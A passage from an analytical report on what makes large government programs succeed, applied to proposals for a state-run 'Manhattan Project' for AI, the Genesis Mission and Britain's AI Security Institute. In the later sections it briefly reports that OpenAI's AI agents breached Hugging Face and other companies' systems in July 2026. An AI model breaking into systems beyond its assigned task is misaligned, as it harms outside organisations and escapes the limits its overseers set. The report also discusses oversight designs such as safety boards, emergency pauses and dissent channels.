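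The practices helped in projects of low and medium novelty and at most levels of technology, but not in breakthrough projects or those using the most advanced technology. This is probably because formal planning depends on experience. A department building its tenth payroll system knows roughly what the work involves, whereas the Manhattan Project's scientists could estimate how much material a bomb would need only to within a factor of ten.

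This result supports Lenfle and Loch's argument that the Manhattan Project worked quite differently from modern project management. It is not strong evidence on its own, because dividing 39 projects by novelty leaves few in each group. The practices might help breakthrough projects somewhat, but the sample may be too small to show it. Auditors also choose which projects to examine, and they may choose troubled ones more often.

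### Insulated leadership

Five of the seven successes had a clearly insulated leader, and none of the failures did. The other two successes were the HealthCare.gov repair, where several people shared the leadership, and Universal Credit, which Neil Couling ran under ten ministers and a program board with its own chair. Naval Reactors, which has the best-protected leader of all, still badly overran the budget for a building.

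Kwak and colleagues found that clear leadership and accountability were common in projects that performed well, and they recommend giving project managers more authority. But a manager can be clearly accountable and still need approval from many other offices, so this finding only partly supports insulation.

More direct evidence comes from Nigeria, where Imran Rasul and Daniel Rogger studied public projects. Projects were completed more often where management practices gave officials more autonomy, and less often where they relied more on incentives and monitoring. This is a correlation, and it could arise because governments monitor difficult projects more closely. *Bureaucratic Competence and Procurement Outcomes* (Decarolis, Giuffrida and colleagues, 2020) cites the Nigerian study but finds no clear harm from incentives in American agencies, and suggests that incentives may work differently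 where public institutions are stronger.

Giving ordinary officials autonomy also differs from putting one powerful head in charge of a program. Both reduce outside interference, but a head protected from outsiders can still interfere constantly with the staff.

### Stable funding

Steady funding distinguishes the successful cases from the failed ones less than any other condition does. The Fifth Generation project and the first versions of HealthCare.gov and Universal Credit all had it and failed. Budget cuts badly hurt Strategic Computing, but its speech recognition work still met its targets.

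Ordinary public programs often have much less stable budgets. In *Overspend?*, Budzier and Flyvbjerg (2012) collected data on 1,355 public IT projects and found that half had suffered budget cuts averaging 75 percent over the previous four years. They do not show how those projects turned out, so their data do not establish how much damage the cuts did.

In *Root Causes of Cost Growth in Major Defense Acquisition Programs*, McNicol (2022) compared 156 completed American weapons programs by whether the Pentagon approved their baselines when defense money was tight or plentiful. In the budget cycle from 1965 to 1986, unit costs grew by an average of 46 percent for the programs approved when money was tight and 18 percent for the others. In the cycle from 1987 to 2009, the figures were 37 percent and 2 percent.

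McNicol's explanation starts with competition among programs. When money is short, a manager can improve a program's chances by making it look cheap. The manager might base the estimate on a lighter aircraft, since analysts use weight to predict cost, or on larger yearly orders than future budgets are likely to allow. The senior official who approves the baseline may accept the optimistic figure because the alternatives are to delay, shrink or cancel something the military wants. The missing cost later appears as an overrun.

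The difference was smaller but still substantial in a regression that also controlled for each program's priority, changes in purchasing policy and later budget conditions. Programs that started when money was plentiful had about 23 percentage points less cost growth. If budgets made no difference, a gap this large would appear by chance about 7 percent of the time, just missing the usual 5 percent standard. The model explained only a quarter of the variation in cost growth.

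Cost growth also differs from cost. Suppose two identical programs each end up costing $12 billion. If one began with an honest estimate of $11.8 billion, its cost grew by about 2 percent. If the other began with an estimate of $8.75 billion, its cost grew by about 37 percent, even though taxpayers paid the same amount. Low estimates still do harm, because Congress might have rejected the second program if it had known the real price.

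Plentiful money can also cause problems. In the same regression, each year a program spent in a well-funded period after approval added 3.7 points to its cost growth. The extra money might have covered costs missing from the original estimate or paid for new features.

McNicol's study therefore supports the claim that programs do better against their baselines if they do not have to understate their costs to get started. This is narrower than the usual case for stable funding, because the study does not test whether a program does better when its own budget stays steady from year to year. Norway's independent cost estimates address the problem McNicol describes, because the consultants who prepare them do not have to win funding for the project.

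Changes in purchasing rules appear to matter less. McNicol found that costs grew less after the Pentagon introduced stricter oversight in 1970, but the many later reforms had no further measurable effect. In an earlier analysis of 151 programs, McNicol found that budgets had a large influence, while policy changes had no consistent effect.

### In-house expertise

The two software cases give the clearest comparison. HealthCare.gov and Universal Credit both failed when their governments could not judge contractors' work, and both recovered after skilled engineers arrived. Every successful program had some technical expertise, although several got it from outside government. The Manhattan Project used university scientists, and Schriever hired a firm that he barred from making the hardware. Strategic Computing and the Fifth Generation project failed despite having talented researchers, because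 they attempted things that nobody yet knew how to do or that the market did not want.

Decarolis and colleagues provide the best evidence from a large sample. They matched records of federal contracts for works and services from 2010 to 2015 with a survey of government employees in 96 bureaus. They measured a bureau's competence by how employees rated the quality of their own unit's work.

The Department of Veterans Affairs and the Department of Justice had the lowest competence ratings, yet their contracts had fewer delays and overruns than those of NASA and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which had the highest. A simple comparison of these results would have been misleading, probably because competent agencies take on harder work.

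To get around this, the researchers used the deaths of relatively young, well-paid managers and other office staff. A bureau does not choose the timing of these deaths, and they are unrelated to how difficult its contracts are, but they disrupt the bureau and tend to lower its measured competence. If contracts then run later and cost more, the loss of competence is a plausible cause.

By this method, raising a bureau's competence by one standard deviation shortened delays by 23 percent, cut cost overruns by 29 percent and roughly halved how often contracts were renegotiated. The researchers estimate that raising every bureau to the level of NASA's Glenn Research Center, which is in the top tenth, would cut cost overruns by $2.6 billion a year.

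The method assumes that a death affects contracts only by making the bureau less competent. It would exaggerate the effect if the people who died had often been managing the delayed contracts themselves, but that seems unlikely to explain the whole result because a bureau has hundreds of employees.

A more important limitation is that the study measured how well an office works, which is broader than technical skill. The researchers found signs that cooperation among employees mattered most. Hiring good engineers may therefore achieve little if they work apart from the people who write the policy and manage the contracts. Universal Credit's second team put these people in essentially the same room.

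Agencies can also lose expertise faster than they can build it. After staff cuts at the IRS, Nina Olson, who had been the agency's National Taxpayer Advocate for 18 years, warned Congress that outside contractors could not supply its internal knowledge of tax administration, according to FedScoop.

### Iterative delivery and shorter projects

Polaris, the HealthCare.gov repair and the second Universal Credit were all delivered in steps. The teams behind the first HealthCare.gov and the first Universal Credit used the vocabulary of agile development, but neither gave real users an early version they could learn from. The bomb and the vaccines succeeded without a small release because their builders could test them in other ways.

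*The Empirical Reality of IT Project Cost Overruns* (Flyvbjerg, Budzier and colleagues, 2022) lists Kjetil Moløkken-Østvold and Magne Jørgensen's earlier comparison of 42 software projects. Projects that used flexible methods took an average of 9 percent more effort than planned, compared with 29 percent for those that completed each stage before starting the next. Average delays were closer, at 10 and 15 percent. The sample was small, and the data came from interviews with managers. Because the methods weren't assigned at random, managers may have chosen flexible methods for easier projects.

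Some officials have reached similar conclusions from experience. Douglas (2023) interviewed 75 people involved in large government software projects in Australia and New Zealand for *Adapting for Inertia*. Their dominant view was that governments should divide such projects into a series of smaller ones. The managers who had done this successfully had worked around the official rules, which favored a full plan and budget at the start. Douglas, who managed projects for the New South Wales government for more than 20 years, recalls a review panel that congratulated one team on its plan. The project finished far over time and budget, and by then its approach had nothing to do with that plan.

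Smaller projects should also be shorter, so several researchers have asked whether longer projects overrun more. Budzier and Flyvbjerg estimate that each additional year adds 4.2 percentage points to the average cost risk. McKinsey's *Mitigating risk in IT megaprojects*, which draws on joint research with Oxford University, gives 15 percent a year.

The two figures may use different units. The article does not specify whether McKinsey's 15 percent means that the overrun itself grows by 15 percent or that it rises by 15 percentage points. For a project with an expected overrun of 20 percent, the first reading gives 23 percent, close to the 24.2 percent that results from adding 4.2 points for an extra year. The second gives 35 percent.

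Later data cast doubt on both figures. Flyvbjerg and colleagues divided a larger sample into short, medium and long projects and found no significant difference in cost overruns. A gap as large as the one observed would arise by chance 93 percent of the time. Delivering in steps may still help because users can find mistakes early, but the evidence that shorter schedules reduce overruns is mixed.

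### How common extreme overruns are

In Budzier and Flyvbjerg's sample of 1,355 public IT projects, the typical project had no cost overrun but took 24 percent longer than planned. However, 18 percent of projects exceeded their budgets by more than 25 percent, and the typical overrun in that group was 130 percent. Staying within budget does not necessarily mean a project succeeded, because a project that loses three-quarters of its funding is unlikely to exceed its original budget.

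Many risk models assume that overruns follow a normal distribution, the bell curve that describes people's heights, in which most results fall near the average and extreme ones are very rare. Budzier and Flyvbjerg calculate that, under this assumption, 99.3 percent of projects would cost between 30 percent less and 25 percent more than budgeted. Only about 0.35 percent would exceed the upper limit, but the actual share was roughly fifty times as high.

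Flyvbjerg and colleagues later examined 4,677 public and private projects and found that large overruns follow a power law. Under a power law, the number of projects falls by the same proportion each time the cost multiple doubles. In their data, the proportion of projects above a given multiple of the estimate, x, is roughly:

share above x = 0.106 × (x / 2)^−1.3, for x greater than 2

The 0.106 is the share of projects that cost more than twice their estimate, calculated from the 495 such projects out of 4,677 reported in Flyvbjerg, Budzier and colleagues' *Author's clarification* (2023). The researchers give the exponent as 2.3, which describes how quickly the number of projects at each multiple of the estimate falls as the multiple increases. For the number of projects above a given multiple, the exponent is one lower, or 1.3.

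For x = 4, the formula gives the share of projects that cost more than four times their estimate as 0.106 × (4 / 2)^−1.3. This is 0.106 × 0.41, or about 4.3 percent.

A fair comparison uses a normal curve centered on the original estimate and wide enough that 10.6 percent of projects still cost more than double the estimate. Its standard deviation is about 80 percent of the estimate. A project that costs four times its estimate is 300 percent over, or 3.75 standard deviations above the center. The chance of exceeding that is about 1 in 11,000.

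| Actual cost | Share under the power law | Projects out of 4,677 | Share under the normal curve | Projects out of 4,677 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than 2 times the estimate | 10.6 percent | 495 | 10.6 percent | 495 |
| More than 4 times | 4.3 percent | About 200 | 0.009 percent | Fewer than 1 |
| More than 10 times | 1.3 percent | About 60 | Practically zero | 0 |

About one project in 23 has a fourfold overrun, but a manager who trusted the normal curve would assume that never happens. The curve in this example is also wider than Budzier and Flyvbjerg's range of 30 percent under to 25 percent over. If it matched that range, even a doubling of cost would have a chance of less than one in a billion trillion.

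These figures need some care when applied to a large state program, because half the projects in the sample had estimates below about $700,000. The most extreme overrun was on a job budgeted at $1,500 that cost $425,000. However, the patterns were similar across project sizes. The sample excludes canceled projects, so the true risk may be higher.

They attribute the power law to dependencies between the parts of a computer system. To test this, they simulated a system of 300 components, each costing one unit. About half had no links to other components, while one had links to 75 others and another to 25. In each run, one component chosen at random overran, and the same overrun passed to every component linked to it, then to the components linked to those. Most overruns stayed small, but one that began in a heavily connected component spread widely. After 5,000 runs, the largest overruns followed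 a power law with an exponent of 2.5, close to the 2.3 in the real data.

The simulation shows that linked components could produce such a pattern, but the researchers acknowledge that they did not test the mechanism on actual projects. They chose the uneven links themselves, although earlier studies of company software had found similar ones. The power law also began only at about 29 times the estimate in the simulation, compared with twice the estimate in the real projects.

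The idea fits HealthCare.gov, where a faulty account system kept people from reaching the rest of the site. If the idea is right, dividing a program into small projects will reduce the risk only when one part can fail without stopping the others. Ten small projects that all depend on the same unfinished database could still fail together. The data cannot show whether iterative delivery helps, because the researchers could not tell which projects had used agile methods.

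### The conditions ranked by strength of evidence

| Rank | Condition | Best evidence for it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | In-house expertise | Contract results worsened when staff deaths made bureaus less competent; two software programs recovered after gaining engineers | The contract study measured how well whole offices work |
| 2 | Iterative delivery | The same two programs recovered after they began releasing and testing in steps; flexible projects needed less extra effort | Other changes came at the same time, and most of the evidence concerns software |
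| 3 | Stable funding | Weapons programs had larger overruns when they began in lean years | The study tested budgets at the start, and three failed cases had steady money |
| 4 | Insulated leadership | Five successful programs had it, and autonomy went with project completion in Nigeria | Emergencies often supplied it along with other advantages |
| 5 | Measurable goal | Six of seven successes had one | The large samples do not measure it directly |

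Expertise ranks first fairly securely, because it is the only condition with evidence designed to separate cause from correlation. Iterative delivery ranks only narrowly above stable funding. Funding has the larger sample, but McNicol tested only a related claim, whereas the two software programs changed how they delivered while keeping the same basic purpose. For a program that builds missiles or submarines, funding could reasonably rank second.

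A low rank means the evidence is weak, not that the condition is unimportant. A measurable goal could rank last even if it matters more than any other condition on the list, because researchers can count overruns more easily than they can judge whether a goal was clear at the start.

The ranking is also less reliable for breakthrough programs, since most of the large samples cover ordinary contracts and software. The cases remain the main evidence for these programs, and they suggest that backups, which are not among the five conditions, also matter. All seven successful cases in the table had some kind of backup. The Manhattan Project had several ways of making bomb material, Atlas had Titan, Polaris had second suppliers, and Naval Reactors began with two types of reactor. HealthCare.gov's repairers built a substitute account system, Universal Credit kept its old software running while engineers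 wrote the new one, and Warp Speed paid for six vaccines.

The failures mostly relied on a single approach. Strategic Computing is a partial exception because it funded rival computer designs, but none could make up for the lack of a working method for computer vision. Backup approaches are expensive, so having them may partly reflect generous funding. But the first HealthCare.gov and the first Universal Credit also had plenty of money, and neither had an alternative ready when its main system failed.

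## Proposals for a Manhattan Project for AI, and what governments have started

Several writers and one official commission have argued or predicted that the US government will take charge of developing artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across most intellectual work. They usually take the Manhattan Project as their example. By early December 2026 the US government had announced no such project, but it had started a large program to use AI in science and a task force to coordinate AI policy. Britain had a public institute that tests AI models. None of the three builds frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models at any given time.

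### Three versions of the project

The best-known proposal came in November 2024 from the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress. It called for a "Manhattan Project-like program" devoted to "racing to and acquiring" AGI (quoted in Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025, *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*). The Commission also wanted Congress to fund multiyear contracts with leading AI, cloud and data center companies, and the Defense Department to give the work its highest priority for supplies. This plan resembled a large purchasing program more than the organization Groves ran for the original Manhattan Project.

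In *The Project*, a chapter of his 2024 series *Situational Awareness*, former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner predicted some form of government AGI project by 2027 or 2028. He expected frightening demonstrations, such as an AI system hacking critical infrastructure, to persuade officials much as experimental results had persuaded skeptical physicists that a bomb was possible. He called his main claim descriptive but also argued that a government project was the only sane option.

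Hastings-Woodhouse takes no position on whether the government should centralize AGI development. Her design, which draws on interviews with experts, is meant to limit the dangers if it does. A board of technical experts, with legal authority from Congress, would have to approve key decisions such as training a new model or giving a system wider permissions. Unlike British gate reviewers, who can only advise, the board could stop the work. Either staff or leaders could trigger an emergency pause. At set checkpoints, the developers would have to present a safety case, an evidence-backed argument that the next stage is safe enough.

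Technical teams would report to the board at regular intervals, whenever a model showed a capability on a danger list, and each time "effective compute" (computing power adjusted for better algorithms) grew by a set factor. The companies' own safety frameworks, which she cites as precedents, used factors ranging from two at OpenAI to six at Google DeepMind. For urgent warnings, she suggests copying CRITIC, an American system for sending critical intelligence to the president. In its first year, CRITIC cut delivery time from nine and a half hours to less than one hour. An internal audit team and a separate risk-monitoring team would check the project's managers.

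| Question | The Commission | Aschenbrenner | Hastings-Woodhouse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who leads? | Not specified | National security officials, with no agency named | The board, with officials from the executive branch |
| How much money? | Multiyear funding, with no amount | Trillions of dollars from Congress | Not among her seven safety features |
| Who does the research? | Not specified | A few hundred company researchers, moved to a secure site | Technical teams, with a separate team for each line of safety research |
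| What role do companies have? | Contractors | Contractors or partners in a joint venture | The government might compel them to accept contracts |

The government would compel contracts under the Defense Production Act, which Warp Speed used to give its suppliers priority. Hastings-Woodhouse notes that experts dispute whether the act allows this. Even if it does, a contract would bind a company but not its researchers, who could resign. The war overcame DuPont's reluctance, and none of the three versions explains what would replace that pressure in peacetime.

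### The case for the analogy

Security is probably the strongest argument. A trained model is a file of numbers, called weights, and anyone who copies the file has the whole model. Aschenbrenner thinks a private company probably cannot protect its weights from a determined state. Protecting them would require strict vetting and constant monitoring of researchers, and physical security for data centers. Hastings-Woodhouse cites a RAND report that also found such theft might be impossible to prevent without government help.

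That finding supports government help, but not necessarily government control. Wellerstein also points out that Soviet spies penetrated the wartime project deeply despite its secrecy. A state project would make theft harder, but its supporters should not assume it would make theft impossible.

A single project could also pool chips and researchers now divided among rival companies. Chessen and Martell estimate that a program on the scale of the Manhattan Project would now cost about $100 billion a year. However, pooling can reduce the number of independent attempts. The Manhattan Project avoided this by funding competing approaches under one leader, and Hastings-Woodhouse proposes something similar for safety research because nobody knows which approach will work.

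Aschenbrenner argues that a company's chief executive should not have sole command of something as powerful as a nuclear arsenal. He writes that courts, elections and military law have restrained governments for centuries, while the special governance structures of AI companies collapsed the first time anyone tested them. He was probably thinking of OpenAI, whose board dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive in November 2023 and took him back within days.

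But most of the restraints he praises did not apply to the wartime project. Wellerstein notes that fewer than a dozen people decided policy on the bomb. Chessen and Martell think secret, centralized development of AGI would put power in too few hands and make the public more suspicious of AI. Hastings-Woodhouse's board would partly address this objection, since Congress would give it powers that the project's head could not take away. She also wants the project to prepare for an internal power grab.

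Supporters also expect a single national project to relieve commercial pressure. A company that delays a model for safety tests may lose customers to a rival that does not, whereas a national project could use part of its lead to solve safety problems. But competition between countries would remain, so officials could face much the same choice as companies do now, with a foreign government as the rival. In Aschenbrenner's own example, officials consider delaying a training run by three months because their safety measurements are ambiguous, and then learn that China has stolen the weights and is racing ahead.

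### What historians object to

Wellerstein complains that "Manhattan Project" now means little more than a big government investment. In Google's collection of digitized books, calls for a new Manhattan Project were rare during the Cold War and became more common only after the Soviet Union fell. He finds a public call for such a project contradictory, because security officers would have silenced anyone who publicly called for the original. He would want another only if there were a threat comparable to a Nazi atomic bomb.

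Supporters of an AGI project can reply that they are describing such a threat. If they are right about the danger, Wellerstein's condition is met, so settling the matter requires a separate judgment about AI in addition to his history.

Martin and Halina argue in *Five Ways AI Is Not Like the Manhattan Project* (2019) that the bomb builders started from well-understood science, had a clear technical problem (whereas the goals of AI keep moving), and could gather most of the relevant experts in one project. The builders also had exceptional funding and feared Hitler.

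The point about science is partly right. Physicists knew by 1942 why a bomb should work, and nobody has a comparable theory of intelligence. But Martin and Halina overstate the difference when they write that the project needed very little new nuclear physics. Measurements of plutonium in 1944 ruled out the design the project's scientists favored. A crash program can therefore succeed despite some large scientific surprises.

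Their point about money is out of date. They estimated that the Manhattan Project cost about $30 billion in present-day money and found no AI project close to that. By 2025, Chessen and Martell thought training a single model could cost $100 billion by 2027.

The difference in expertise still matters. The war let the US government recruit nearly all the physicists it needed, from a young American generation and refugees from Europe, while AI researchers work for competing companies. An October 2026 opinion article in Mint adds that the government started the atomic project, oversaw it throughout and understood the science. With AI, officials would take over a technology that private firms already understand better than they do.

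Martin and Halina accept one similarity, that building the technology is only part of success. The atomic scientists built a working bomb but could not control how politicians used it. A state AGI project could have the same problem even if its engineers met every technical target.

### One weapon or a general input

Martin and Halina prefer to compare AI with the electrical grid, which grew piece by piece, began in private hands and later needed regulation. Critics of Aschenbrenner's forecast have developed this comparison by pointing out that every modern army needs electricity, but the state mostly buys power like other customers. Governments keep a bomber's design secret without controlling every power station and steel mill that contributes to it. If AI is a similar general input, the military can buy models from companies and protect only its own data, software and plans.

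This argument depends on how much work it takes to turn a general model into something dangerous. Electricity needs a factory and a weapon design before it can help an enemy, but a stolen model might need far less. Khaleej Times' *Trump names national intelligence chief* (2026) reports that AI systems belonging to OpenAI breached Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, in July 2026. The breach is some evidence that general models can cause harm without a secret military stage, but it does not show that they could decide a war, as Aschenbrenner expects later systems to do.

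Aschenbrenner partly answers the comparison by citing Boeing, which built long-range bombers with the military and then used the technology in its 707 airliner. He expects companies to develop civilian uses of AI in the same way, but thinks the government needs to control the first, most dangerous period. The critics doubt that this period will have a clear end, or that there will be a clear line between military and civilian models.

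Chessen and Martell also regard AGI as a general-purpose technology, and they would model a national program on Apollo. The program would be public and led by civilians, and it would fund alternatives to the dominant type of AI model, build shared data and energy infrastructure, and help schools and small businesses use AI. This fits their view that a country gains more from using AI widely than from inventing it first. But Apollo is an odd model for spreading the use of AI because it never had to win over customers, as Grossman pointed out in discussing energy policy.

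### Races against opponents who were not running

People who warn against an AGI race usually cite the mistaken fear of a German atomic bomb. Germany decided against a full-scale program in 1942 because officials expected a bomb to take three or four years, too late to affect the war, and needed the labor and materials for other weapons.

In the late 1950s, American analysts also feared that the Soviet Union would soon have hundreds of ICBMs. A 1961 intelligence estimate put the actual number at four, when the United States had about forty Atlas and Titan missiles in service. Critics of an AGI race conclude that a country can speed up a dangerous technology because it greatly overestimates a competitor's progress.

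Defenders can reply that neither mistake was foolish at the time. The Allies could not know what was happening inside the German program, and a German monopoly on the bomb would have been a catastrophe. Jay Clayton, the US director of national intelligence, makes a similar argument about China: "the risk of not being first is high." Chessen and Martell fear that a militarized project would itself provoke a race, which America might lose because China can build power stations much faster.

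China is clearly competing in AI, but this does not show that it is approaching AGI so quickly that a few months' delay in America would be disastrous. Good intelligence gathering could help determine whether it is. Hastings-Woodhouse's proposal includes a division to track foreign progress, and she wants leaders to remain free to abandon the race. The Manhattan Project had no strong version of either safeguard, and it continued after Germany surrendered.

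### The Genesis Mission

The White House's *Launching the Genesis Mission*, an order President Trump signed on November 24, 2025, calls for an effort to speed up science with AI that is "comparable in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project." The Department of Energy is building a platform that connects government datasets, supercomputers, AI models and automated laboratories. The energy secretary is responsible for carrying out the order, and the president's science adviser provides general leadership. Darío Gil, the department's under secretary for science, directs the work.

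The order gave the secretary 60 days to list at least 20 scientific challenges, 90 to identify computing resources, 120 to choose the first data and models, and 240 to review robotic laboratories. Within 270 days, he was to try to demonstrate a first version of the platform on at least one challenge. The department announced 26 challenges, according to ExecutiveGov's *DOE Unveils 26 S&T AI Challenges Under Genesis Mission*, and it unveiled the platform within the first year. The department also aims to double the productivity and impact of American research within ten years, a goal not in the original order.

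The Department of Energy selected 278 projects for the Genesis Mission in July (*Secretary of Energy Chris Wright Announces First Genesis Mission Projects*, 2026). Universities lead 168 of them, national laboratories 87, companies 19 and nonprofit organizations 4. The largest is a three-year, $60 million project to make nuclear plants faster to build and cheaper to run. In October, the department announced 12 larger awards worth $159 million and put the first-year total at 297 projects (*Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence*, 2026).

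Scientific American noted that the order came without a defined budget. FedScoop's *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding* reports that about 15 agencies have since committed more than $5 billion and companies $2.5 billion. Much of the companies' share is computing time and access to models. Even if all of this were cash for a single year, the total would be about a thirteenth of the $100 billion that Chessen and Martell give as the modern equivalent of the Manhattan Project.

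Both chambers of Congress rejected the White House's request for $1.2 billion for the department's AI and quantum office. A Senate committee's draft in November 2026 instead recommended up to about $467.8 million for Genesis work across three offices. Lawmakers had not agreed on a final figure by late November, and temporary funding at the previous year's level was due to expire on December 11. In *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In* (Zhang, 2026), Gil disputes reports that his office is taking money from other research to pay for Genesis.

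The AI models that Genesis trains are for particular sciences. One project, for example, will expand a database of RNA structures fivefold to train models that could help engineer crops. The general-purpose models come from industry. Broadband Breakfast's *Trump Energy Official Believes Genesis Mission Will Unlock Rapid Scientific Discovery* (2026) lists Anthropic, Google and OpenAI among the department's partners and reports that the plan relies on the companies' supercomputers. Gil told FedScoop, in *Energy Department to present early iteration of Genesis Mission platform this year*, that people often focus too much on the AI and forget that it is "AI for something." Genesis resembles the Manhattan Project in its use of national laboratories, but it is mostly a customer for frontier AI.

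### The Super Intelligence Force

On October 4, 2026, President Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, with Clayton as its head. He has told federal agencies to call AI "super intelligence." The Pentagon renamed its AI office the Super Intelligence Office in November, but its existing programs continue unchanged, according to The Vanguard USA's *Pentagon Renames CDAO the Super Intelligence Office* (2026).

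Cybernews' *Trump announces “Super Intelligence Force” to ensure America dominates in AI* describes a small group of senior officials. Its leaders include the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon's chief technology officer and the government's personnel director. They report to the president and his chief of staff. The group has 120 days to assess the risks and opportunities of AI and recommend a role for the federal government. It will also review how the government learns about AI breaches and other incidents.

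Like Schriever, Clayton has a short reporting line to the top, but he has no system to build. Financial Express' *Who is Jay Clayton?* reports that the Force will not function as an AI research laboratory. Eastern Eye's *Trump's AI power move* reports that it coordinates policy and is not a conventional regulator. Clayton is a lawyer with no background in the technology industry. If the 120 days began with the announcement, his report is due around February 1, 2027, and it could recommend a larger government role.

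For now, the administration is relying on companies to police themselves under a voluntary accord they signed at the White House in late September. iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (2026) reports that company representatives met US officials in early December to discuss the next steps. The companies promised to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. An independent committee to oversee those teams should meet by January 31, 2027. Like Hastings-Woodhouse's plan, this one includes audits and a supervisory committee, but Congress has not given the committee power to stop a company from training a model.

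### The UK AI Security Institute

The British government set up its AI Safety Institute in November 2023 and renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025. It is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology and employs its own researchers and engineers, some of whom came from companies such as OpenAI and Google DeepMind. They test frontier models for dangerous abilities, including help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, and study how well the companies' safeguards work. The institute also publishes testing software.

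Of the three bodies, the institute comes closest to the technical office Rickover built, because its government staff can examine a model themselves instead of relying on the developer's account. But it has much less authority than Naval Reactors, which can refuse a contractor's design. The institute tests unreleased models by agreement with the companies and cannot block a release. A country that wanted its own frontier model could use the institute's staff to evaluate it, but would still need people who had trained models at that scale to build it, and most of them work for the companies.

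## Frontier AI development tested against the conditions

A government that set out to build its own frontier model would first have to decide what counts as finishing. It could aim for an end state, such as AGI, or for a score on a benchmark, a fixed set of problems that researchers use to compare models. Or it could set a safety limit, such as never attacking a computer outside the model's assigned task.

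### Goals that expire

AGI has no agreed test, and better models have not produced agreement on one. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, its announcement of the model released in September 2026, reports near-perfect scores on several difficult tests. A commentary on the launch, noze's *GPT-6 Astra*, notes that in the same tables the model ranks fourth on a general index of intelligence and last on another broad exam. Two people could accept all these figures and still disagree about whether Astra is AGI. For the same reason, a program whose only goal was AGI would have trouble convincing Congress that it had succeeded.

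Benchmark scores are easy to check, but they go out of date quickly. FrontierMath Tier 4, a benchmark from the research organization Epoch AI, consists of research-level mathematics problems. In July 2025 the best model, o4-mini, solved 6.3 percent of them (Wolf, 2025, *FrontierMath benchmark shows AI struggling with advanced mathematics*). GPT-5 Pro later solved 13 percent (Epoch AI, *FrontierMath Tier 4*), and GPT-5.4 Pro solved 38 percent (Epoch AI, *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*). Astra scored 97.6 percent, and by the end of September 2026 the newer GPT-6.1 Sol had reached 100 percent (LLM Reference, *FrontierMath Tier 4*). An agency that had adopted 50 percent as a five-year target in July 2025 would have seen private companies pass it within 14 months.

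The first and last of these scores come from slightly different tests. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026) records that in June 2026 the organization corrected 12 of the 50 problems and removed seven. The changes explain little of the rise, because even if the original answers to all 19 problems were wrong, o4-mini would have solved only about 10 percent of the other 31. But if all 19 were wrong, a perfect mathematician would have scored only 62 percent on the original set, so a contract that paid for a high score on it could have been impossible to fulfill honestly.

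A harder test can replace an expired one, and the same model then looks weak again. *FrontierMath Erdős*, by Adamczewski and Bloom, uses 68 mathematical conjectures that were still open in August 2026. A model must prove or disprove each one in Lean, software that checks every step of a proof. Astra solved two of the 68, or 3 percent.

A safety limit should last longer than a score because it can stay the same while models improve, but it is difficult to measure. When Hastings-Woodhouse compared the companies' safety frameworks in 2025, only xAI had named the tests it would use to track dangerous abilities, and it had not decided which scores would trigger a response. She wants a government project to set two thresholds for each ability. The project's leaders would be told when a model reached the lower threshold, well before it reached the higher one, at which work must stop.

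Some of the successful programs changed direction too. Los Alamos gave up the gun-type plutonium bomb, and the Polaris office abandoned a liquid-fuel missile for a solid-fuel one, but everyone still knew what a working weapon would do. A state program could therefore tolerate constant changes in AI methods if it had a fixed goal, but AGI does not provide one.

The goal could instead come from outside AI. Townhall's *Don't Pace the Frontier. Point It at Cancer* (2026), an opinion article, proposes that the Genesis Mission aim to cure cancer before President Trump's term ends. Success would be hard to check by then, although the goal sounds more definite than AGI. Cancer is many diseases, and doctors often judge treatments by five-year survival, which nobody could know until 2032 for patients treated in 2027. A narrower goal, such as halving the time a national laboratory takes to test a new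 battery material, would be less inspiring but much easier to check.

### Whom insulation would shut out

The head of a government AI project would want the freedom that Schriever had when hiring staff, buying chips and building data centers, and the case for it is just as good. But that insulation could also exclude people who doubt that the model is safe.

In *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, Gibbons (2026) criticizes much of the comparison between AI and nuclear weapons but thinks it usefully highlights the danger of giving one person enormous responsibility. An American president can order a nuclear launch alone. Most Americans are uncomfortable with this, according to polling she cites, and some other nuclear powers require more than one person to decide. She sees a similar danger in company chiefs deciding when to release powerful models. A state project with a single insulated head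 would transfer that power to an official without dividing it.

Secrecy would make the problem worse. After OpenAI's agents broke into outside companies' systems in July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies signed an open letter urging the industry to "pace the frontier," according to Townhall. Staff on a classified project could hardly have published such a letter.

As a substitute, Hastings-Woodhouse proposes an internal channel for dissent that would have to resolve complaints, not just record them. Someone else could argue the case so that the employee stayed anonymous. She also suggests protecting employees who reasonably believe that a disclosure would make a catastrophe less likely, a looser standard than the "substantial and specific danger" in existing law. These measures would help, but unlike a public letter, which employees can sign without anyone's permission,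 they depend on officials taking the complaint seriously.

The project could meet this condition if it limited what outsiders may block. Its head would control staff, contracts and technical methods, while a board like the one Hastings-Woodhouse describes could veto only a few decisions, such as training a larger model. If the board could also block purchases and appointments, the project would soon resemble the missile program before Schriever got rid of the 38 approvals.

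### An 18-month budget and a four-month doubling

Federal budget work starts about 18 months before the fiscal year it covers, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Executive Budget Process Timeline*. The timing varies somewhat by agency, and the US Department of Education's *Budget Process* puts the start about 15 months before the fiscal year begins and 26 months before it ends.

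Researchers often describe AI progress by the length of task a model can complete, measured by how long the task would take a skilled person. If this length doubles every four months, it grows about 23-fold in eighteen months (18 / 4 = 4.5 doublings, and 2^4.5 ≈ 23). The table starts with a model that can do one-hour tasks and adds a slower rate for comparison.

| Point in the budget process | Months since planning began | Task length, doubling every 4 months | Task length, doubling every 7 months |
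|---|---|---|---|
| Planning begins | 0 | 1 hour | 1 hour |
| The fiscal year opens | 18 | About 23 hours | About 6 hours |
| The fiscal year ends | 30 | About 181 hours | About 20 hours |

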